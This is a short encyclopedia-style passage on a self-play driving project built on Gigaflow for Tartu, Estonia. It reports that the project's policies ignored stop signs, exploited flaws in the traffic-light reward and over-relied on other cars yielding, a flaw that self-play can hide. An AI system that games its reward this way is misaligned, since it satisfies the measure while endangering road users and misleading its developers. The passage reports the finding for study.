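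A later project built on Gigaflow's ideas, aiming to drive in Tartu, Estonia. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the project's policies crossed specially built junctions without collisions but performed worse than Gigaflow on standard benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited flaws in the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play can hide this overreliance because the other cars have learned to give way in the same situations.
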